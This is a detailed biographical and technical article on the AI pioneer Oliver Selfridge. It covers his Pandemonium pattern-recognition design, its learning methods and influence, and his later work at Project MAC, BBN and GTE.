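# Oliver Selfridge: his career and his work on learning machines

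## How did a student of Norbert Wiener become one of the first AI researchers?

Oliver Selfridge (1926–2008) was a London-born mathematician and computer scientist who spent most of his career on machines that learn, especially to recognise patterns such as letters. He is best known for Pandemonium, a design he presented in 1958. Before that, he studied under Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, and took part in two meetings, in 1955 and 1956, that brought together the first researchers in artificial intelligence (AI).

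### From London to MIT

Oliver Selfridge's grandfather, the American retailer H. Gordon Selfridge, opened the Selfridges department store on Oxford Street in 1909. Much of what is known about Oliver's early life comes from his own account, chiefly in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, which the AI researcher Phil Husbands conducted in May 2006. He remembered taking to mathematics at seven or eight, which delighted his father, who knew none. At thirteen he entered Malvern College, an English boarding school that let pupils move ahead in their strong subjects, and there he covered as much calculus as MIT taught in two years. Around the end of the 1930s the store's board removed his father and grandfather, and the family left for the United States. An obituary in the Vineyard Gazette, a Massachusetts newspaper, dates the crossing to 1940 and repeats a story he often told, that torpedoes hit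 the ships ahead of and behind theirs.

After a year and a half at Middlesex School in Massachusetts, Selfridge started at MIT in 1942 at sixteen, the youngest in his class by more than a year. At about seventeen he joined the Navy's V-12 programme, which paid his bills and kept future officers in college, so he stayed at MIT and graduated in mathematics in 1945 at nineteen. He was commissioned just after Japan surrendered and saw no combat. The Vineyard Gazette reports that he served on the Pacific island of Kwajalein, where he learned to snorkel.

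He then went back to MIT as Wiener's graduate student but never earned a doctorate. According to *Oliver G. Selfridge ’45*, an obituary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he left to work in computing before earning any advanced degree.

### Wiener's circle

Cybernetics was Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system acts, senses the result, and uses that result to correct its next action. In his conversation with Husbands, Selfridge gave the example of a finger muscle. Signals run from the spinal cord to the muscle and back, forming a closed control circuit. This circuit moves the muscle, and the brain's motor cortex adjusts only the circuit's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a given signal. An engineer would describe an automatic steering mechanism in much the same terms, and Wiener's programme was based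 on that similarity.

Two other members of the circle, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young mathematician Walter Pitts, had worked out what nerve cells might compute. Their paper of 1943, which appeared when Pitts was nineteen or twenty, used an idealised cell now called the McCulloch–Pitts neuron. Every input to the cell is either active (1) or silent (0). The cell has a threshold, and it fires when the number of active inputs reaches that threshold and no inhibiting input is active. Take a cell with two ordinary inputs, *a* and *b*, and none that inhibit:

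| *a* | *b* | Active inputs | Output with threshold 2 | Output with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2, the cell computes AND, because it fires only if both inputs are active. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. A cell with a threshold of 0 and one inhibiting input computes NOT, because it fires except when that input is active. AND, OR and NOT are enough to build any formula of elementary logic, so a net of such cells can calculate. But the cells in this example don't learn, so somebody has to choose their thresholds and wiring.

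Selfridge shared rooms with Pitts and with Jerome Lettvin, who later recorded from single nerve fibres in the frog's eye. He and Pitts had long conversations about cognition, and Selfridge traced his own work on the subject to two papers by McCulloch and Pitts, the one from 1943 and another from 1947 on how a brain perceives visual and auditory forms. He and Lettvin influenced each other, and each later acknowledged the other in print. In the summer of 1948, as Selfridge remembered it, he and Pitts climbed the Tetons in Wyoming and then joined Wiener in Mexico City. That year he also published a mathematical paper on waves in heart muscle, a subject that Wiener and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had opened two years earlier. Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, also published in 1948, mentions Selfridge by name. By 2006 Selfridge thought that he and Lettvin were probably the only people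 named in it who were still alive.

The circle broke up in 1952. Selfridge told Husbands that Wiener accused him, McCulloch and Pitts of corrupting Wiener's daughter Barbara, on the word of Wiener's wife Margaret, who thought the group too free in its ways. Selfridge, who was not a neutral witness, called the charge "absolutely false" and said that Wiener refused to speak to them for the rest of his life. He referred readers to *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's 2004 biography of Wiener, which also attributes the break to Margaret's accusation.

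Selfridge believed the quarrel destroyed Pitts, who had depended on Wiener. If it did, the decline was slow. In March 1955 Pitts could still give a long and very funny commentary on Selfridge's work, and Selfridge said that Pitts made a real contribution to the frog experiments of 1956 and 1957.

### Lincoln Laboratory

By then Selfridge was at Lincoln Laboratory, a military electronics laboratory run by MIT. The Vineyard Gazette reports that he joined in 1951, while other accounts imply about 1952. If the earlier date is right, he left Wiener's circle before the quarrel, so the quarrel was not the reason he left.

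His first project at Lincoln, under the engineer Bill Davenport, was building a secret radio system that used what engineers now call spread spectrum. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that a noisy channel can carry at most *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second, where *B* is the bandwidth in hertz and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. To send 1,000 bits per second through a band of 1,000 hertz, the signal must be at least as strong as the noise. If the same message is spread over 100,000 hertz, the required ratio drops to only about 0.007. The signal can then be far weaker than the noise, which makes it hard for an enemy to find or jam.

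Selfridge told Husbands that this was the first such system and that nobody built another for twenty years. His word is the only evidence for both claims, and someone doing classified work would not necessarily have known what other laboratories were building.

Selfridge soon led a group that worked on problems ranging from communications to pattern recognition. Marvin Minsky, who later helped found MIT's AI laboratory, joined the group for "a couple of summers" according to Selfridge, or one according to the Gazette. Selfridge said they first met in 1953, when Minsky was a Junior Fellow at Harvard. In *Oliver Selfridge's work at Lincoln*, Minsky recalled that he had first come across Selfridge's work in a book by the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky, and was surprised to find that Selfridge was still around and about his own age. Lincoln Laboratory existed mainly to build automatic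 radar against Soviet attack, but Selfridge's group was working on about five hard problems, including how to make a machine transcribe hand-sent Morse code. Minsky thought Selfridge was dramatically inventive and very good at gathering people around him.

### Averaging and edging

Selfridge's first paper on AI, by his own description, was "Pattern Recognition and Modern Computers", which he presented in Los Angeles in March 1955. A companion paper by his colleague Gerald Dinneen covered the programming. Both appear in the Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the 1955 Western Joint Computer Conference* (1955), along with comments by Pitts and by the Harvard psychologist George Miller.

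The problem is that no two handwritten A's are alike. Many psychologists, Miller remarked, had imagined that the brain keeps a trace of everything it has ever seen and matches each new image against the whole store. Anyone who tries to build such a machine finds out quickly that it cannot remember so much or make so many comparisons in the time allowed. Selfridge and Dinneen had their program boil the image down first:

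1. The image enters as a two-dimensional array of points.
2. An operation called averaging makes each point depend on the patch around it, so that stray specks tend to vanish and small gaps to fill.
3. Another, called edging, keeps the boundaries between light and dark and drops what lies inside them. A solid square ten points on a side has 100 dark points, and edging leaves 36.
4. The program applies operations of this kind in sequence, until what remains is a handful of features. For a square, Selfridge said later, these include a corner and a line.
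5. It compares those features with a memory much smaller than a store of whole images would be.

The learning happens in step four. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a California think tank that did research for the Air Force, chaired the session. He explained in his introduction that the set of operations was fixed, but that nobody had specified in advance how to choose a sequence of them. The machine had to find sequences that told one letter from another.

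Averaging and edging came from biology. Pitts pointed out that one fibre in the optic nerve responds to light over a fair-sized patch of receptors, which is a kind of averaging. He also cited Stephen Kuffler's recordings from single cells in the retina. Light at the centre of such a cell's field and light at the rim have opposite effects and tend to cancel, so the cell responds most where brightness is uneven, which is close to edging. Pitts said that Selfridge and Dinneen knew the physiology as well as he did and had copied it on purpose. He was less impressed by the likeness between their learning mechanism and biology. His comments are the clearest contemporary evidence that Selfridge took the eye's early operations, but not its wiring, from his time in the McCulloch–Pitts circle.

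Two other Lincoln researchers, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley, did imitate the wiring, so the two approaches had already separated by then. In the same session they described simulated nets of sixteen threshold elements, eight for input and eight for output, joined at random by connections of adjustable weight. They trained the nets to drive the output one way for the input 11110000 and the other way for 00001111. The program added one unit to every weight that had just helped an element fire when the output moved in the right direction, and lowered those weights when it moved in the wrong direction. Most nets learned the task, even when each input digit was flipped a quarter of the time. Clark and Farley then froze the trained nets, tried all 256 possible inputs, and found that the nets tended to sort them by which half held more 1s, though with many mistakes. The nets had really learned,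 but the problem was very small, and Selfridge and Dinneen were already working on the alphabet.

Selfridge told Husbands that, as far as he knew, he was the first to describe features exactly enough for a computer to use them, but that he thought many others had reached the idea independently.

### The talk at RAND

Allen Newell, the program's most important convert, was won over before the paper appeared. He was in his twenties and studying how Air Force radar crews make decisions. Selfridge remembered that they met at RAND in 1954, talked for a couple of hours and went to dinner, after which Newell "turned on fully to AI". Selfridge mistakenly called him a psychologist from Carnegie; Newell was on RAND's staff and did not move to Pittsburgh until 1955.

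Newell gave a similar but more dramatic account. Herbert Simon, his closest collaborator, writes in the memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) that Newell used to call Selfridge's talk his "conversion experience". According to Simon, Selfridge presented a primitive but working program that learned to recognise letters and other patterns. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) quotes an autobiographical sketch in which Newell recalled seeing at once that people could build adaptive systems far more complex than any yet made, and would program them on digital computers. Simon dates the talk to September 1954, but Laird and Rosenbloom place it on a Friday afternoon in mid-November.

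Before the talk, on a long drive that summer, Newell and Simon had discussed using computers to simulate human problem solving, but they had then gone back to studying organisations. Newell already had the theory and some experience of making computers handle symbols, and Selfridge showed him a machine doing it. Within months Newell had designed a chess program that would set its own goals and subgoals. By August 1956 he, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, one of the first working AI programs, proving theorems.

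### Los Angeles, 1955

Newell presented the chess design at the same Los Angeles session as Selfridge's paper. Half a century later, Selfridge described that session to Husbands as the first meeting on artificial intelligence and said that he and Minsky had run it. He was right that Newell spoke, but the rest of his account has little support in the proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers. The session was titled "Learning Machines", Ware chaired it, and the papers were by Clark and Farley, Selfridge, Dinneen, and Newell. Minsky neither spoke nor commented, and neither he nor Selfridge appears in the conference's committee lists.

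Selfridge may still have had a large informal part in planning the session. He and his Lincoln colleagues supplied three of the four papers, one of his old roommates was a commentator, and Ware used a comparison of Selfridge's to tie the session together. In it, Clark and Farley's nets were like nervous systems at the dawn of evolution, Selfridge's own program was like a growing child learning to recognise things, and Newell's chess player was like a grown man coping with his life. The only evidence of Minsky's part is Selfridge's memory.

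### Dartmouth, 1956

The obituaries give Selfridge a larger role in the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which many people treat as the birth of AI. The Vineyard Gazette wrote that he helped to organise it, and The Tech wrote that he did so with four colleagues. *Founding Father of AI Oliver Selfridge Dies at 82*, a notice from MIT's AI laboratory, CSAIL, names him and Minsky as organisers of "the first public meeting" on AI. It places that meeting at Dartmouth, which looks like a confusion with the Los Angeles meeting.

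The documents from the time give him a smaller part. The funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), has four authors: John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, Minsky, Shannon, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. These four were probably the colleagues the obituary writer had in mind. They wanted to invite Selfridge. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history drawn from the participants' papers, reports that his name came up early in the planning, as a man connected with Wiener's cybernetics group, and that Minsky pressed strongly for him. By Selfridge's account, Wiener had not spoken to him for three years.

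On 26 May 1956, McCarthy listed Selfridge as coming for four weeks of a workshop that ran for about eight. Selfridge did attend, and he is on the lists of names that two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More, each drew up. But most people stayed for less time than planned, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff were there throughout. Solomonoff's brief notes on what Selfridge said record an interest in how learning works, which sentences resemble questions, and what logic would suit a game.

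When Husbands asked about the workshop, Selfridge credited McCarthy as "a founding trigger" and used the word "our" only for the earlier meeting in Los Angeles.

Grace Solomonoff writes that McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics, because he found it too focused on analogue feedback and did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. Selfridge, who had been Wiener's student, said instead that AI included the ideas of cybernetics but had a different focus, and that its key power was learning. He thought Dartmouth had influenced the field mostly through publicity, because it got national attention that the Los Angeles meeting never did. He also thought Newell had used Dartmouth to persuade many people that symbolic reasoning mattered, which was a different line of research from the one Selfridge and Minsky had been following.

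## How does Pandemonium work, and what became of it?

Selfridge took three more years to turn the ideas of his Los Angeles paper into Pandemonium. "I work incredibly slowly", he told Husbands. He presented the design at the symposium "Mechanisation of Thought Processes", held on 24–27 November 1958 at the National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory at Teddington, near London. The symposium's *Proceedings* (1959) list Minsky, McCarthy and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby among the speakers. Selfridge took the name from *Paradise Lost*, in which John Milton coined it for the capital of Hell.

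### Four levels of demons

Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) addresses how to recognise patterns that nobody can fully specify in advance. A programmer can't list every shape that people will read as an R. Selfridge's own example was a speech typewriter, a machine that types what it hears, which many people had been trying to build without success. He suggested only that Pandemonium seemed, on paper, less rigid than many earlier proposals, not that it could learn to transcribe speech.

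Pandemonium divides the work among many small processes, which Selfridge called demons, all running in parallel. He thought this was usually the more natural way to handle data. It also makes learning easier, because a programmer can change one nearly independent part and see whether the whole improves. If every part acted directly on every other, a single change could upset the whole machine.

The demons work at four levels:

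1. Data demons store the image and pass it on.
2. Computational demons, which later writers usually call feature demons, each calculate one thing about the image, such as how clearly it contains an upright stroke.
3. Cognitive demons, one for each possible answer, combine the features. Selfridge called the strength of a cognitive demon's response its shriek.
4. A single decision demon picks the answer with the loudest shriek.

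Selfridge began with a simpler version in which each cognitive demon compared the whole image with its own letter. But many letters share strokes and loops, so the demons would have repeated much of each other's work. He therefore moved the shared calculations to a separate level.

Each cognitive demon computes a weighted sum. If the feature demons' outputs are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₙ, the response for letter *i* is

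*D*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*d*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*d*ₙ

where *w*ᵢ₁ is the weight that letter *i* gives to the first feature. Every cognitive demon receives the same features, so only the weights distinguish the demon for P from the demon for R.

The table below uses invented weights for those two letters and three features. Each feature demon outputs a number from 0, if the feature is absent, to 1, if it is unmistakable. The image is a hastily written R whose diagonal leg is barely visible.

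| Feature | Output | Weight for P | Weight for R | Added to P | Added to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright stroke | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Closed loop | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Diagonal leg | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| **Response** | | | | **2.35** | **2.30** |

P wins by 0.05, so the machine misreads the letter. If P's weight for the leg drops from −0.5 to −1.0, its response falls to 2.20 and the machine correctly identifies the letter as R. This change does not affect how the machine reads a well-formed P, which has no leg.

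### Learning the weights

In a real machine, nobody knows the right weights beforehand. In Selfridge's first kind of learning, which he called feature weighting, the program searches for them by hill-climbing. It makes small changes to the weights and keeps those that raise its score. The score measures how well the machine is doing its task, so a person has to tell the machine when it is wrong. Selfridge thought, tentatively, that a machine might eventually be able to monitor itself.

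Selfridge pictured each complete set of weights as a point on a landscape, with the score as its height. Two letters and three features give six weights, so the landscape has six horizontal dimensions. The program first tries random points until it finds one that scores noticeably better than the others. From there it takes small random steps. When a step raises the score, the program continues from the new point. He compared the procedure to a blind man climbing a hill.

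The climber can get stuck on a false peak, a point higher than everything near it but lower than the best point elsewhere. Here is an invented case with only one weight to adjust:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters read correctly | 60% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

A program that starts at 1 and moves one place at a time will climb to 2 and stop, because the scores at 1 and 3 are both lower. It never reaches the 90% at 6, which a program starting at 5 reaches in one step.

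Selfridge expected, or at least hoped, that with many weights, false peaks completely cut off from the main one would be unlikely, because a point with no way up in one direction would often have a way up in another. He added that only experiments on each individual problem could settle the question.

Selfridge was also concerned about where the search begins. A program that starts on flat ground, far from the foothills of a high peak, is unlikely to find the peak, because no small step improves its score. Learning to ride a unicycle is similar, since staying on for one second takes longer to learn than stretching that second to a minute. Chess is the opposite, because a beginner soon improves a little but finds it very hard to become very good. Selfridge thought part of a trainer's job was to get the learner onto the foothills.

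### Replacing the feature demons

Better weights do not help much if the features are poor. Selfridge's second kind of learning therefore changes the feature demons. After adjusting the weights for a while, the program calculates each feature demon's worth. This is the sum of the weights that all the cognitive demons attach to it, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the first table, before the correction, the loop is worth 3.0, the leg 2.5 and the stroke 2.0. The program drops the demons that are worth least, makes new ones from the survivors, and adjusts the weights again.

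In this example the measure correctly identifies the stroke as the feature to drop, since the stroke adds the same amount to P and R and so doesn't help distinguish them. But worth is only a rough guide, because raising both of the stroke's weights to 5.0 would make the stroke look like the most valuable of the three features without changing any choice between P and R.

Selfridge proposed two ways of making new demons. In "mutated fission", the program copies a useful demon and changes some of its settings at random. In "conjugation", it combines the outputs of two useful demons. Of the sixteen logical functions of two yes-or-no inputs, ten depend on both, and Selfridge's program would use versions of these that work on graded outputs. For instance, multiplying the outputs for the loop and the leg gives a new demon that responds strongly only if both are clearly present.

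Conjugation makes the machine more powerful as well as more varied. Suppose an image belongs to a class only when exactly one of two features, *a* and *b*, is present. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* alone can separate that class from the rest. If conjugation supplies the product *ab*, a cognitive demon can recognize the class with ordinary weights, because *a* + *b* − 2*ab* equals 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

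Selfridge still described this second kind of learning as a plan. One difficulty was that a feature demon is a small program, and random changes can stop a program from running or put it in an endless loop. He would first have to write the demons in a standard form that could survive such changes.

### The trial on Morse code

Selfridge chose hand-sent Morse code as Pandemonium's first task, beginning with telling dots from dashes. Morse was simpler than handwriting because the input is only a series of durations, with the key either down or up. It was also a problem his group at Lincoln Laboratory already had.

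In perfect Morse, a dash lasts three times as long as a dot, and the gap between two letters is three times the gap inside a letter. People do not keep to these proportions, and they speed up and slow down as they send. If an operator's dots last 60 milliseconds and dashes last 180, a machine could call anything over 110 milliseconds a dash. But if the operator then slows to half speed, the dots last 120 milliseconds and the machine mistakes every one for a dash. A feature demon that compares each mark with its neighbours would do better, because the dots are still a third as long as the dashes. Misjudged gaps also cause errors. A dot followed by a dash is the letter A, but with a longer gap between them the same two marks spell ET.

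Lincoln also produced a finished Morse machine that worked on different principles. *Machine recognition of hand-sent Morse code* (Gold, 1959) describes MAUDE (Morse Automatic Decoder), a special-purpose transistor computer that printed messages on a teletypewriter. MAUDE made decisions at several levels, using the relative lengths of dots and dashes, the Morse code itself and some elementary properties of language. Knowing the code helps because no letter has more than four marks, so if the machine finds five in a row with no letter gap, it has either received a numeral or missed a gap.

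Gold reported that MAUDE successfully decoded the Morse of between 90% and 95% of 184 operators. This is a percentage of operators, not of characters decoded correctly. The result shows that a machine could cope with the irregular timing of real operators. It provides little evidence about whether Pandemonium could learn, because MAUDE's designers had supplied its knowledge of Morse and of language.

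Worthie Doyle gave Pandemonium's general approach a better test with a program he built at Lincoln to read hand-printed letters. The program used more than thirty feature tests and learned from several hundred labelled examples. It correctly identified nearly 90% of letters in unfamiliar styles and sizes. That was a good result for its time, though people, rather than the program, had chosen the features.

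### McCarthy's comment and the frog's eye

In the discussion at Teddington, McCarthy suggested that Pandemonium might also model conscious behaviour. Activity inside each demon could correspond to unconscious thought, and the demons' shouts to one another could correspond to conscious thought. This went well beyond Selfridge's design, in which results pass upwards from level to level and cognitive demons do not hear one another. In the 1980s John Jackson worked out a version closer to McCarthy's idea. His demons sit in the stands of an arena, and any that become excited enough join the active demons on the field, where they can excite others.

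Pandemonium's connection with biology was closer. While Selfridge was developing it, his friends Lettvin, McCulloch and Pitts were recording from the frog's optic nerve with the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. Their 1959 paper, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", reported that some nerve fibres respond to a moving edge, for example, and others to a small dark object with a curved outline, such as a fly. The retina was therefore sending features to the brain, not just a record of light and dark at each point.

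Selfridge told Husbands that the two groups regularly discussed their work. In the frog paper's acknowledgements, the team wrote that his experiments with pattern-recognising machines had helped drive them to the work and that his criticism had partly shaped it. The dates also suggest that the groups influenced each other. Selfridge's 1955 paper on features came before the frog experiments of 1956 and 1957, which came before the Teddington talk. The British physiologist Horace Barlow had already found signs of "fly detectors" in the frog, so neither group invented the idea of a feature detector.

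By Selfridge's account, the Journal of Neurophysiology rejected the frog paper because it contained no real data, "like numbers", so the team published it in an engineering journal. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later won a Nobel Prize for work that included discovering cells in the cat's brain that respond to lines at particular angles. In 2006 Selfridge was still annoyed that, as he remembered it, they had not credited Lettvin in their Nobel lectures.

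### Random nets and flat ground

Selfridge returned to hill-climbing with Minsky in "Learning in Random Nets", a paper they gave in London in 1960 and published the next year. The paper is about networks whose connections start out random and change through reward, much like the small nets Clark and Farley had trained in 1955. Minsky and Selfridge described an obstacle they called the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. In many hard problems, a small change to the machine makes either no difference to its performance or a very large one. The landscape is then mostly level ground with cliffs, so a climber taking small steps wanders without learning anything.

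The example of P and R shows how this happens. Moving P's weight for the leg from −0.5 to −0.6 lowers its response from 2.35 to 2.32, which still beats R's 2.30. The machine gives the same wrong answer, so a program that counts only right and wrong answers cannot detect that the change was in the right direction. At −0.7, P's response drops to 2.29 and the machine correctly answers R.

Minsky concluded in his 1961 survey "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" that, on really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all was a more basic trouble for hill-climbing than the false peaks people often thought were the main one. Selfridge had already raised this problem in 1958 with his unicycle. The later paper made the objection more serious by giving a reason to expect flat ground in the problems that mattered most.

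### Pandemonium in psychology

Psychologists took up the design more readily than engineers did. Ulric Neisser, who wrote an article with Selfridge on machine pattern recognition in 1960, used Pandemonium to explain how people search for a letter. His subjects looked down a list of lines for a target letter. Creative Computing's *Computer-Based Experiments in Cognitive Psychology* (1976) explains that the time per line is the total search time divided by the number of the line on which the target appears. Someone who finds the letter on line 20 after ten seconds has spent half a second on each line.

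Neisser suggested that during such a search only the target's cognitive demon is working. A person looking for a Z would then only need to notice that each O or Q lacks the features of a Z, without identifying it. This would explain why Neisser's subjects found a Z faster among round letters than among angular ones.

Pandemonium also predicts which mistakes people will make. Letters that share features should be easy to confuse, so someone who glimpses an R should be more likely to report a P than a Z. When experimenters flashed letters briefly or made them hard to see, people's errors generally followed this pattern. Guessing weakens this evidence, because a person who has seen only part of a letter may guess, and the guess will tend to share features with the letter. Later experiments that measured reaction times avoided some of this problem and still gave similar results.

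The effect of context was harder to explain. People identify a letter more easily inside a word than on its own, but in Selfridge's design information flows only upwards, from image to answer, so knowledge of words cannot help identify letters. Later models of reading kept the levels of features and letters and often let information flow downwards as well. Rotation is also a problem, because an H on its side has two long horizontal strokes instead of upright ones, and the machine may need another demon to recognise it. With enough such additions, Pandemonium would begin to resemble the large store of whole images it was meant to replace.

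Pandemonium is best known from Leanne Hinton's drawings of its demons in *Human Information Processing*, a 1977 psychology textbook by Peter Lindsay and Donald Norman, according to Mind Hacks' *pandemoniums friendly demons* (2021). The companion site to Oxford University Press's *Sensation & Perception, 4e* still offers a working version in which students choose a pattern and watch the demons respond. The site attributes the model's fame to its structure, which turned out to resemble the brain's in some important ways, and to Selfridge's entertaining description. The resemblance is strongest for the feature demons. Brain cells that respond to lines are good evidence for an early stage that detects features, but not for a separate demon for each letter or for learning by hill-climbing.

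### "Nobody uses it"

Selfridge told Husbands in 2006 that Pandemonium was a powerful idea that people liked, "but nobody uses it". This was roughly true in a literal sense, since engineers did not build their recognition systems out of competing demons whose weights changed by random trial. But Husbands had just credited the paper with drawing together parallel processing, adaptive networks with several layers, and feature detectors, all of which were in wide use by then.

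A present-day network that classifies images has much the same structure as Pandemonium. It passes an image through successive layers, computes weighted sums of features, and usually chooses the answer with the largest final value. Mind Hacks credits Pandemonium with inspiring the neural network research that led to modern machine learning, but it was one of several influences. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who also spoke at Teddington, had independently developed the perceptron, a network with adjustable weights.

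Pandemonium differs from modern networks mainly in how its weights change. Selfridge's program makes a random change to the weights and checks whether the score has improved. Modern networks mostly use backpropagation, a method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the error, and by how much. The program can then change all the weights at once in a direction that should reduce the error.

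This difference grows with the size of the network. On a smooth slope with *n* weights, a random step typically gains or loses about 1/√*n* as much height as a step of the same length straight uphill. That fraction is about 1/28 for a Pandemonium with 26 letters and 30 features, which has 780 weights, and about 1/32,000 for a network with a billion weights.

Backpropagation also needs a smooth measure of error. With such a measure, the move from −0.5 to −0.6 in the example would count as a small improvement, though it doesn't change Selfridge's count of right answers. Backpropagation also needs features that change smoothly with their settings, so that the error can be passed back to the earlier layers. Selfridge's feature demons could be any small programs, so he had to improve them by selection.

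That second kind of learning is closer to the genetic algorithms that John Holland developed in the 1960s and 1970s, which keep the better candidates in a population and make new ones by mutation and recombination. In 2006, Selfridge spoke well of both neural nets and genetic algorithms but faulted them for relying on a single evaluation function. Pandemonium had relied on one too, since the same running score guided all its learning.

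## What did he do at Project MAC, BBN and GTE, and as a government adviser?

In 1963, five years after he presented Pandemonium, Selfridge moved from Lincoln Laboratory to MIT's main campus to help run Project MAC, the first large-scale effort to develop time-sharing. He later spent ten more years at Lincoln, eight at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and ten at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company. For much of his career he also advised the US government.

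### Project MAC

Time-sharing lets many people use one computer interactively at the same time. In the early 1960s most programmers punched their programs onto cards, handed the deck to an operator and came back hours later for a printout. A misplaced comma could make a run useless. If a program had five mistakes, and each appeared only after the previous one was fixed, the programmer needed six runs to get a correct result, or 18 hours at three hours a run. At a time-sharing terminal, the programmer could correct each mistake and try again at once.

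The method works because most users are thinking or typing at any given moment. A supervising program runs each user's program briefly in turn. If 30 people share a machine and each turn lasts a tenth of a second, nobody waits more than about three seconds for a turn. Long calculations are slowed down, however, and a job that needs a minute of computing could take half an hour if all 30 users were busy.

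MIT had built a working time-sharing system before Project MAC began. According to *History* on Multicians, a site about a later MIT time-sharing system, the information theorist Robert Fano learned about computing around 1960 in a course taught by McCarthy and Fernando Corbató. In the spring of 1963 MIT set up Project MAC to expand the work, with money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The initials stood for both Multiple-Access Computer and Machine-Aided Cognition. Fano (1964) explained the connection in *The MAC System*. He wanted a person and a computer to work on a problem together, in conversation, so the machine had to be easy to reach "both physically and intellectually".

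The Vineyard Gazette says Selfridge ran the summer study that opened Project MAC in 1963 and then served as associate director until 1965. The staff list that Project MAC published for the period to July 1965 names Fano as director, Selfridge as associate director and R. G. Mills as assistant director, although some profiles say Selfridge directed the project. A 1964 report from Lincoln Laboratory, where he had worked earlier, still listed him in one of its division offices, and The Tech wrote that he did much of his Project MAC work at the laboratory.

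By 1965 people from fourteen academic departments and four research laboratories were taking part in Project MAC. Civil engineers used the system to design bridges, biologists to view models of DNA and protein, and speech researchers to simulate the human larynx. Minsky's AI group connected a television camera to a computer and used it to track simple moving objects. Selfridge is not on that group's staff list, so his part in the project seems to have been mainly management. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing programme when the project began, later helped name an imagined computer assistant, OLIVER, after Selfridge.

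### Lincoln again, then BBN

Selfridge returned to Lincoln in 1965 and stayed until 1975. During those years he apparently took part in the Cambridge Project, in which MIT and Harvard used Defense Department money to build computer tools for the behavioural sciences. Students protested against it in 1969 because they feared the military would use the results. Two of its leaders, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and the psychologist Douwe Yntema, had been on Project MAC's staff list. The obituaries do not mention the Cambridge Project, and it is unclear what Selfridge did for it.

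Selfridge left Lincoln for BBN in 1975. BBN had begun in 1948 as an acoustics firm and then moved into computing. *A Culture of Innovation* (Walden and Nickerson, 2011) collects accounts of the company by people who worked there. One contributor, Frank Heart, had also come from Lincoln, after 15 years there, and led the BBN team that built the switching computers for ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Selfridge's time at BBN is the most thinly documented part of his career. The Vineyard Gazette reports only that he worked there on AI and communications technology.

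### Learning machines at GTE

In 1983 Selfridge became chief scientist at GTE Laboratories in Waltham, Massachusetts, and stayed until he retired in 1993. He helped set up a machine-learning group there, and Richard Sutton, Charles Anderson and Judy Franklin worked in it. Sutton and Andrew Barto, of the University of Massachusetts, were developing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of from labelled examples. They later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work.

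The best evidence of Selfridge's own research at GTE is a 1985 conference paper, *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, in which he, Sutton and Barto taught a program to balance a pole on a simulated cart. A hinge joins the bottom of the pole to the cart, which runs along a short track. Fifty times a second, the program pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Its only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of the track. By then it may have made hundreds of pushes, with no indication of which were correct.

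The program sorts every situation into one of 162 regions, using the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. It learns which way to push in each region and how close each region is to failure. If the pole usually falls soon after the system enters region C, the program learns that C is dangerous. If region B usually leads to C, it then learns that B is dangerous too. The program can then detect that something went wrong when the system enters B, without waiting for the pole to fall.

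Selfridge and his co-authors tested whether the program would learn a hard task faster if it first learned an easier one. They measured the average number of times it failed before it could keep the pole up for 10,000 steps, or about 3.3 minutes.

| Final task | Failures when learning it directly | Failures when learning easier tasks first |
|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times heavier | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
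| Pole two-thirds as long and heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track of 2 metres instead of 4.8 | More than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

Starting with an easier task helped most on the short track. The program learned on a track of 4.8 metres, then 4, then 3, then 2, and failed less than a third as often as when it started on 2. Starting with the light pole did not reduce the total number of failures in learning to balance the heavy one. But a program that could already balance the light pole needed only 20 more failures to adapt, and a working robot will often have to adapt in this way as its parts wear or its load changes.

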